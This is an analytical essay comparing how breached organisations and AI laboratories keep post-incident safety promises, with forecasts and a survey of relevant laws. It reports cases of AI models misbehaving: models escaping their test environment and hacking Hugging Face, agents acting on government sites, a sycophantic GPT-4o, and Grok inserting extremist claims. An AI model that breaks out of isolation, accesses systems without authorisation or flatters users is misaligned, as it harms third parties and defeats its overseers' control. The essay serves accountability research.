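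A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose many organisations each launch three rockets, and every launch has a 50% chance of failing regardless of earlier results. For each organisation that fails in at least one of its first two launches, we calculate the share of those failures after which the next launch also fails. The average share across organisations is 42%, not 50%, so organisations seem to do better after failing even though their chance of failure never changes. The bias shrinks as the number of launches grows, but most breached firms have only one or two recorded breaches, so studies of repeat breaches are especially exposed to it.

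The clearest measurement of decay comes from flood insurance. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) compares yearly counts of insurance policies in US communities before and after large floods. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood and then fell steadily, returning to its earlier level within about nine years. If it fell by the same amount each year, half of the increase was gone after four or five years.

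That is far slower than the three and a half months in which security leaders say attention to a breach fades. But the two figures measure different things, because a homeowner can keep renewing a flood policy without thinking about floods. The flood figure is therefore probably a better guide to how long organisations keep software subscriptions than to how long management attention lasts.

Gallagher also found that the number of flood insurance policies rose in communities that had not been flooded but watched the same local television, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. If news of a breach similarly leads other firms to invest in security, comparisons with unbreached firms understate how much investment a breach causes.

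One flood changes a place's long-term flood risk very little, so a household that had good reason to buy insurance in the first year usually has the same reason in the ninth. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted people who forget past floods or never learned about them, for example because they recently moved to the area.

### Why the effort fades

Organisations forget a breach partly because the people who remember it leave. UT Austin News lists employee turnover, new executives and reorganisation among the causes. OPM fits this pattern. Between 2016 and 2026, GAO sent letters about GAO's most important recommendations to at least eight heads of OPM, five of them acting. In 2021 GAO reported that the lack of Senate-confirmed leadership had contributed to a lack of attention at the top to OPM's work on skills shortages. That finding was not about security, but an acting head is just as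 unlikely to start a long computer project. Microsoft closed its central security group seven months after Satya Nadella became chief executive, though Charney's account gives no sign that Nadella cared less about security.

Competing goals are easier to see in both cases. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage, apparently because it worried more about another outage than about an old key. It also made money by selling security features separately. The State Department detected the email theft only because it had paid for a premium licence that included the necessary logs, and British victims without those logs found it harder to check what the hackers had done. OPM's risk assessment stopped for lack of resources, and in 2018 its inspector general criticised a culture that minimised the role of the chief information officer, according to IAPP's *Report finds OPM has remaining security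 recommendations to implement*.

Success can also make an organisation less careful, because nobody sees the failures it prevents. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro describes how an organisation prevents a repeat of its failure, feels safe and relaxes, while journalists and the public move on. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but when an engineer prevents a theft by replacing a key on time, there is nothing for them to see. In Microsoft's case, for example, skipping the replacement would have looked harmless for about two years.

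OPM doesn't fit this last explanation. Auditors told it about its weaknesses every year, before and after the breach, so it had little reason to feel safe. Much of its record shows unfinished repairs rather than forgetting. It knew what to fix but had too little money, authority or continuity to finish the work.

Organisations can also focus on the wrong things. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures caused by human error absorb so much of an organisation's limited attention that it learns other lessons less well. After a breach that began with an employee clicking on a malicious link, for instance, a firm might spend a year on training and never ask why one stolen password could open the whole network.

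A security practice is most likely to last when nobody has to remember to do it. Google's automatic key replacement continues through outages, reorganisations and changes of chief executive unless someone deliberately turns it off, whereas Microsoft's manual process depended on people continuing to do it.

### Attackers who adapt

Research on accidents applies only partly to security, because attackers, unlike floods or faulty valves, look for ways around the last repair. The findings about people probably carry over, since every organisation loses staff and has competing demands on its budget, but the harm caused by a fall in effort may differ.

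Suppose a control blocks 80% of attacks at first, and each year attackers shift a tenth of the attacks it still blocks to routes it doesn't cover. After ten years the control blocks 0.8 × 0.9^10, or about 28%, even if the company has maintained it perfectly. The rates are invented, but Microsoft describes the same process in its July 2026 report, writing that attackers move to the next path whenever it closes one. A security programme that stays the same therefore gets weaker, unlike a well-maintained dam, which still holds back the same river after ten years.

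Security teams have some advantages in remembering danger. Rockets and drugs seldom fail, so a safety team may go years without a reminder of the risk, whereas most large companies face attempted attacks all the time. Attackers also have habits, so past attacks can help defenders prepare for later ones. Researchers link the hackers who stole Microsoft's key both to Operation Aurora in 2009 and to the theft in 2011 of secret keys from RSA, a maker of login devices. Those two attacks warned cloud companies about the threat much more specifically than one flood warns about the next. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that every other major cloud provider had worked to address this threat in its systems.

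But a breach, unlike an explosion, can go unnoticed. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Microsoft learned of it from a customer. A drug company that relaxes after five years without a serious error at least knows it has had none, whereas a company that has seen no breach in five years may have missed one, particularly if it has cut back on the people who read the alerts.

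## What AI laboratories promised after incidents, and what they did

The AI laboratories' promises worth checking date from 2025 and 2026, too recently to show whether the laboratories will slowly move away from them, as Microsoft did from its 2002 commitment. The evidence can show whether a company did what it said within a year or so, but not whether it will still be doing it in 2030.

This record covers promises that companies made publicly after a particular incident, at least six months ago, and that an outsider could in principle check. Kept and broken promises count equally. The record also includes promises made after a breach in July 2026 because of that breach's importance, but the judgement on them is provisional because six months have not yet passed.

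This rule leaves out incidents that a company keeps secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which found out when *The New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024. OpenAI made no public promise after the intrusion, so there is none to check. A laboratory that discloses its failures gives outsiders more to criticise than one that stays silent, and most of the cases below come from OpenAI.

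These cases also differ from the breaches in earlier sections because most involve a model that behaved badly or people who were harmed. Only the July 2026 case is a breach.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training methods and build more guardrails.

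A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI promised, without setting deadlines, to add such tests, to treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch even when users liked the model, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

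OpenAI kept the promise about tests within about three months, when it published sycophancy results for its next main model, GPT-5. The promise to announce updates is much harder to check, because outsiders can't count unannounced updates. OpenAI also planned an extra trial phase with volunteers, but only "in some cases", so it could hardly break that promise.

The clearest test of the promise to block launches came 17 months later, in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

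Delaying a leading model is expensive, so the delay is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the 2025 promise was the reason. It came two months after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The 2025 update was also a different case, because users liked it and only the testers' unease counted against it. A popular model that flatters people would be a harder test of the promise than one that exceeds its authority.

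It is also unclear whether OpenAI fixed the right thing. The company put much of the blame on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying the update launched with a system message (standing instructions) that had unintended effects. Both explanations may be right, but they require different fixes. The new tests are still useful because they can detect flattery whatever its cause.

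### Users in distress

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. That month, the company published a post about how ChatGPT handles people in distress. According to Gizmodo, the post also came amid coverage of violent incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, so it wasn't a response to the lawsuit alone.

OpenAI admitted in the post that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and said it was already working to improve them. This matters because somebody in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours. Outsiders would find it difficult to measure any improvement, because they would need to run the same long conversations on the old and new versions, and OpenAI controls access to both.

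In early September OpenAI made a much more specific promise, to introduce parental controls within a month, and it launched them that month. In October it started sending sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, GPT-5 Instant, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. Its work on protecting teenagers continued, and a year later it was using software to estimate which users were under 18 and planning tighter limits on what they could learn about weapons.

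Some of the other plans are too vague to judge. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI was working on recognising risky behaviour, such as going without sleep, and on guiding users towards trusted contacts and therapists. The plans, as described there, include no deadline or criteria for completion.

OpenAI also said in the August post that its reviewers could report a user to the police if they found an imminent threat to others. Two months earlier, it had banned a user in Canada for violent conversations and decided not to report her.

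### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them students at her former school. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account. Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, followed up with a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She made four main promises:

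- to keep strengthening the criteria for reporting users to the police, and to work on transparency about those reports
- to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police
- to direct users in distress to local helplines
- to get better at catching banned users who open new accounts

The letter contains no deadlines, and some of the changes seem to have begun before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that outside experts had helped OpenAI refine its criteria "several months ago", and that the company would now report the account it had banned in June 2025. Changes that were already under way would not count as effects of the shooting in a difference-in-differences analysis.

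Her statement also raises the possibility that OpenAI judged other users by rules it later found too strict, and only a review of past cases would identify them. Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to such a review. BetaKit asked the company about it for *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm it. If a later inquiry found that OpenAI never carried out the review, the company could reply that it had never publicly promised one.

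Eight months after the letter, OpenAI published its first figure for reports to law enforcement. It made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters, so it is unclear whether the number had risen or fallen.

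OpenAI can evidently publish such figures regularly. Its *Trust & transparency* page says that in the first half of 2026 it received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies, and made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. A count of its police reports by country, in the same format, would largely settle whether it has kept its promise of transparency to Canada.

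A case in Brazil suggests why the promise of direct contacts matters. Rijo reports that OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The police arrested a man accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The man's lawyer denies the charge. An extra step like this could delay the police by hours when a threat is imminent. Only OpenAI and the police can easily confirm whether the company has set up direct contacts in Canada.

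British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026, and its attorney general said that the company had taken no meaningful steps to address the community's concerns, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police in June 2025 and that its leaders decided against it. OpenAI maintains that the conversations did not meet its threshold at the time.

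The attorney general represents one side of a lawsuit, and her statement is hard to reconcile with the 200 reports unless none of them came from the changes OpenAI promised. Still, the lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence than OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), but a court could order it to.

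The case could also make laboratories legally liable for safety promises they carry out carelessly. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a briefing based on the court filings, lists the province's eight claims, one of which is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and report threats and then did so carelessly. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. If that one succeeds, laboratories will have a stronger reason to carry out their safety promises properly, but also a reason to make fewer promises or word them more vaguely.

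OpenAI has since made a promise that will be easier to check. In October it said it would publish a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't said which figures the reports will include.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and pledged to support a joint investigation.

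OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. Its later report, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, concludes that to solve hard tasks, the models had turned to methods their developers never intended. The first view leads to promises of better isolation for the test environment, and the second to promises of changes to the models' training.

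Other AI executives demanded more details. On 24 July, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report once it had finished its review, but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). It kept this promise in full, publishing the report about a month later. In the report, OpenAI admitted that it had seen models escaping from their isolated test environment in late May and had let the test continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*), an admission that a company worried only about its image would have left out.

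In mid-September the company disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would start publishing such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). This is a good start, but two disclosures within ten days, while the incident was still in the news, are little evidence of whether the company will keep publishing the reports.

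OpenAI took both one-off and recurring safety measures. AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model with 'stronger safeguards' after hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it had restricted its models' internet access and was monitoring most uses of them, including all internal use where a model can operate tools.

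The pause was expensive, but it is over. Monitoring costs money every month, and it works only if somebody acts on what it finds. In May, OpenAI noticed the escaping models but carried on.

OpenAI published its November account almost four months after disclosing the breach. By that point after a breach, attention had faded at about half of the organisations in ManageEngine's survey. OpenAI was under far more public pressure than most of those organisations. The first six-month check is due in late January 2027.

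### xAI and Character.AI

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. The company promised to publish the prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to create a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

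xAI published the prompts straight away. But in early July, less than eight weeks after the first incident, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. This time xAI blamed a change to other code, which by its own account had been live for 16 hours.

Under Böhme and Moore's weakest-link model, one would expect a second failure to come by a different route if the first repair had worked. The second failure may therefore not count against the promise to review changes to the prompts. It counts more against the promise of constant monitoring, which should have caught bad answers whatever caused them. The failure lasted sixteen hours, a long time under constant monitoring, although outsiders don't know when the team first noticed it.

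From 2024, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors. In late October 2025 it promised to end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, and the company says it did so on schedule. Keeping to that date would not show how well the ban works, which depends on how many teenagers get past the age check.

### Eleven promises compared

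The table rates the main promises that are at least six months old. "Dropped" would mean that a company had stopped doing what it promised or had clearly failed to do it. "Unverifiable" means that the public evidence doesn't show whether the company kept its promise.

| Company and date | Promise | Deadline | Evidence | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Test models for sycophancy | None | Results published after 3 months | Kept |
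| OpenAI, May 2025 | Block launches over bad behaviour | None | One model held back after 17 months | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Announce even subtle updates | None | Unannounced updates are invisible | Unverifiable |
| xAI, May 2025 | Publish Grok's prompts | Immediate | Published at once | Kept at first |
| xAI, May 2025 | Monitor Grok around the clock | None | Faulty code live for 16 hours after 2 months | Unverifiable |
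| OpenAI, August 2025 | Improve safeguards in long chats | None | Needs old and new versions to compare | Unverifiable |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Introduce parental controls | One month | Launched within the month | Kept |
| Character.AI, October 2025 | End open-ended chats for minors | 25 November 2025 | Ended on schedule, by its own account | Kept |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Be transparent about reports to police | None | One worldwide total after 8 months | Partly kept |
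| OpenAI, February 2026 | Set up contacts with Canadian police | None | Known to OpenAI and the police | Unverifiable |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Catch banned users who return | None | Known to OpenAI | Unverifiable |

The companies kept all three promises that had a date or an immediate start. Of the eight that had neither, they kept one and partly kept two, and the other five can't be verified. This doesn't show that deadlines alone make companies keep their word, because a company is most likely to name a date when the work is nearly finished. OpenAI's parental controls, for example, were probably well under way when it announced them. A date still lets everyone see whether the company has met it.

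Most of the kept promises are also easier to maintain. Parental controls stay in the product unless somebody removes them, just as a risk committee continues until the board abolishes it. Most of the unverifiable promises, such as monitoring Grok's answers or catching banned users, require continuous work.

No promise in the table is rated "dropped", but this offers limited reassurance. If a promise has no deadline and no measurable result, a company can gradually stop keeping it without anyone being able to say when. The oldest of these promises will be two years old in May 2027, so there is no evidence yet at 24 months, and the evidence at six and twelve months is mostly what the companies chose to announce.

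None of the promises specifies a budget or a number of staff either, so neither excess investment nor its half-life can be calculated for any of these companies.

### The White House commitments

A larger study covers promises that did not follow an incident. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting their limitations and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024.

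The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%. Time may explain part of the difference, because the first signatories had about 17 months to produce evidence and Apple had five.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Three questions covered cybersecurity practices, detecting insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. The average score was 17%, and only five of the 16 companies scored above zero: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

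This commitment is the closest to the security investment that breached firms promise. A company got a point only if it had published evidence, so the low score of 17% means that the public can't tell whether most companies kept the promise, and it shouldn't be read as the share that did. A laboratory with excellent protection that says nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would score zero. Some of the companies also largely don't develop their own models, and so have few weights to protect.

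The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. A company that already tested its models before 2023 got credit for continuing. Wang, Huang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they have done anything they wouldn't have done otherwise, which is the same question that excess investment addresses for spending.

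The companies' own reports don't show whether they kept up their investment after an incident. In an account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described teams for forecasting catastrophic risks, researching safety and alignment, and enforcing its usage policies. This shows that the teams existed in February 2025, but not whether they had kept their staff.

Because no incident prompted these commitments, they are an imperfect guide to the promises in the table. A company that has just had an incident is under more pressure to act, but is also more likely to make a hasty promise it later regrets. The study can't show which effect is stronger.

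*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a newer scorecard by critics of the company, grades OpenAI's first year under an agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure its business. The agreement gave OpenAI's controlling foundation a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the board of the commercial company. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of its 11 directors now sit only on the foundation's board. The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

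### Checks by outsiders

Scorecards built on public documents are limited by what companies publish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, went further by reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its own models. The review (METR, 2026) dealt with models automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and it published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences.

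The Google and Facebook assessors whom Gray criticised mostly confirmed what managers told them, whereas METR published its own opinion of Anthropic's argument. But no consent order requires Anthropic to let METR review its next report.

METR was checking an argument about risk, not a promise made after an incident, but the same kind of access could settle several of the unverifiable cases in the table. A reviewer inside OpenAI could look up whether a named contact in the Canadian police exists, sample banned users to see how many had returned, or pick a random week and check whether anyone had responded to the alerts from the company's new monitoring.

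## What the breach record predicts for AI laboratories' promises

No AI laboratory's post-incident promise is two years old yet, so a forecast of whether such promises will last that long has to rely on organisations whose breaches happened earlier. Those organisations have tended to do more, or to keep it up for longer, when the breach was expensive, when an outsider discovered it, when the public was watching, when an order set specific duties, and when the new measure became routine.

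Someone outside OpenAI discovered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, as the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states pointed out in a letter to the company. They wrote 13 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the company also faces plenty of scrutiny. That scrutiny may last longer than it does for a retailer with a single breach, because OpenAI keeps having incidents to disclose. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

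The cost is harder to judge, partly because Hugging Face bore some of it. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks and now faces legal action in several states, but a company with fast-growing revenue can absorb much of that cost.

AI laboratories mostly lack specific legal duties. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a consent order is probably its 2025 agreement with California about its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a concession that "safety will be prioritized", which is far harder to check than Equifax's one-week deadline for repairing critical flaws. Google and Meta have accepted FTC orders, but these mainly concern privacy.

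Whether outsiders discover a breach and how much publicity it gets seem to affect how strongly an organisation reacts in the first months, while orders and routines help to keep the reaction going. AI laboratories get plenty of publicity but are under few orders, so the breach record predicts that they would react strongly in the first year but may not keep it up in the second.

### How laboratories differ from breached firms

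Laboratories can grow so fast that security spending rises in dollars while falling as a share of revenue, so the usual measures of security investment conflict. Suppose a laboratory with revenue of $10 billion spends $100 million a year on security and, after an incident, promises to spend much more. A year later it spends $200 million, but its revenue has reached $30 billion. Security spending has doubled, while its share of revenue has fallen by a third, from 1% to 0.67%. After another year of the same growth, the laboratory spends $400 million, or 0.44% of revenue.

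Whether to look at total security spending or spending relative to growth depends on what the money protects. If a laboratory's budget doubles while its number of customers triples, it can probably protect its model weights better, because guarding one set of weights doesn't take three times as much work when three times as many customers use the model. But the number of alerts from customers' agents may well triple, which would leave a third less money for each alert. Growth can also hide a laboratory's fading interest in safety. A laboratory that is hiring everywhere rarely has to cut its safety team, so the only sign may be that the team stays the same size.

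Promises to delay a model are unusually expensive to keep because a laboratory that waits three months may lose customers to a rival that launches. A retailer, by contrast, loses no customers by repairing its software within a week when its rivals take a month.

The small number of leading laboratories makes each one easier to watch, but it also makes difference-in-differences unworkable. That method needs a comparison group of laboratories without incidents, and hardly any exist. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. Any laboratory without an incident would have read about the incidents elsewhere and reacted to them.

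A privately owned laboratory has no public share price to fall, and it doesn't have to describe its security oversight in annual reports to the SEC. Its employees partly make up for this. The California complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about losing control of AI, and the attorneys general drew on what people familiar with the company's training practices had told Reuters. Hotel chain employees, by comparison, rarely resign publicly over security. However, late amendments to California's AI law narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

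Laboratories make promises about their conduct as well as their spending. A budget cut is recorded in an organisation's accounts, but outsiders may be unable to tell when a laboratory quietly tolerates more bad behaviour from a model before launch.

### Laws that can hold a laboratory to its word

Four kinds of law can now attach a penalty to a broken safety promise:

| Law | Who can check | Maximum penalty |
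| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, with access to documents and models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
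| State laws on deceptive practices | State attorneys general, by subpoena | Varies; Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation |

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to turning a voluntary safety plan into a duty. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Among other things, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and responds to serious incidents.

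But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A laboratory that has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test could therefore lawfully drop the promise by explaining why. A promise that appears only in a blog post may not count as part of the framework. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

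In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law as requiring little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it (Fortune, 2026).

A company that breaks the framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Lawmakers reduced the maximum fine from $10 million during drafting, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

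California said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, Constantin reports.

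The 10^26 threshold could also become a loophole, since a laboratory that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing may fall below it. A state department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

The public will learn little from the incident reports that SB 53 does require from companies, because the emergency services office keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymised totals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims, but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment.

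New York's RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds and also requires companies to follow their own frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The new office can also make rules about what companies report after an incident. It could use that power to ask a laboratory every year about its promised repairs, which would be unusually useful for measuring follow-through. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

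The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for the company with revenue of $20 billion.

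The European Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed its voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to meet the AI Act's duties. ITPro reports that Meta declined. Meta must still reduce serious risks, because that duty comes from the Act. A post-incident promise matters under the Act only if it is part of how the company reduces those risks. The AI Office has had its powers for just four months, too short a time to show how readily it will use them.

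Laws against deceptive practices cover ordinary promises best because they can apply to anything a company tells the public. The heading of California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI claimed to test its models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies. Alabama is investigating the same breach under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

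Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each misled user as a violation, the maximum penalty for 100,000 users would be $1 billion.

However, these laws probably work better against false statements than against promises that a company stops keeping. A company that promises monthly reports in good faith and stops after a year has broken its promise, but it may not have deceived anyone unless it still claims to publish them. Investigations can also be slow. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, and according to the November complaint, OpenAI had so far replied to the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

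State laws may not survive in their present form. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that a court order was preventing Colorado from enforcing its AI law while xAI challenged the law. In September, leading AI executives endorsed President Trump's plan for the industry to regulate itself, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the federal government hasn't withdrawn entirely. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the FTC was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

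WilmerHale describes three new California laws that add outside checks. Two set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI. The third requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets injured children or their parents sue. A company like Character.AI could then face both audits and private lawsuits over its treatment of minors, a combination that none of the laws in the table provides.

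### A forecast for three types of promise

The percentages below are the author's judgement, not measurements. Each is the chance that a laboratory is still keeping a promise, meaning that someone with full access to the company would find the promised measure still in place. They apply to promises specific enough to check. The first three columns of figures assume that no law covers the promise and no outsider checks it.

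| Type of promise | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months, with a legal duty the company can rewrite | 24 months, with fixed legal duties and outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-off action, such as launching parental controls | 75–90% | 75–90% | 70–85% | 75–90% | 85–95% |
| Recurring effort, such as reading alerts | 60–80% | 45–70% | 25–55% | 35–60% | 60–85% |
| Restraint on release, such as holding back a model that fails a test | 70–90% | 50–75% | 30–60% | 35–65% | 50–80% |

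The main evidence on one-off actions is that AI companies kept all three promises that had a date or an immediate start. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few cases and no other information, gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%, for the next such promise. Companies should keep a smaller share of promises without a date, which are often further from completion, as OPM's slow progress on its post-breach repairs suggests. The 80% estimate hardly falls over time because finished features tend to stay in place.

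The breach record is most discouraging about recurring effort. The estimate is still higher than the rapid loss of attention in ManageEngine's survey would suggest. More than half of the respondents also reported improvements, and the ransomware victims that Hajizada and colleagues studied were still ahead of their peers after two to three years. The midpoints of the ranges fall from about 57% at 12 months to 40% at 24, which implies a half-life of a little under two years. That is much longer than the three and a half months for attention after a breach and shorter than the four or five years for flood insurance. It seems about right for monitoring. A company that has paid for the software won't switch it off as soon as managers lose interest, but somebody has to keep reading the alerts.

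Whether a laboratory keeps a promise of restraint depends more on how many models it launches than on how much time passes. Suppose it launches four models a year, each launch has a 20% chance of conflicting with the promise, and the company breaks the promise in half of those conflicts. The promise then has a 10% chance of being broken at each launch, and a 0.9^n chance of surviving n launches. That is 81% after six months, 66% after a year and 43% after two years. With eight launches a year, it would be 19% after two years.

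The inputs are guesses. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case, but one case can't establish how often a laboratory will accept such a delay. A promise also counts as honoured even if no model has yet tested it, so the six-month figure is less reassuring than it looks.

A law like SB 53 should raise these chances only modestly, because a company can change its framework and the penalty is small. Suppose an earlier launch is worth $100 million to a company with revenue of $20 billion. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine for a company that size, $600 million, would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it exceeded one in six. An EU duty could therefore move the estimate for restraint towards the last column, if the AI Office shows that it will impose large fines.

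The last column assumes terms closer to those of the FTC's newer orders, which set specific duties and require an assessor to show the evidence. The FTC has caught few companies breaking its data security orders, but many lapses go unnoticed. The ranges allow for a good number of these and would otherwise be even higher.

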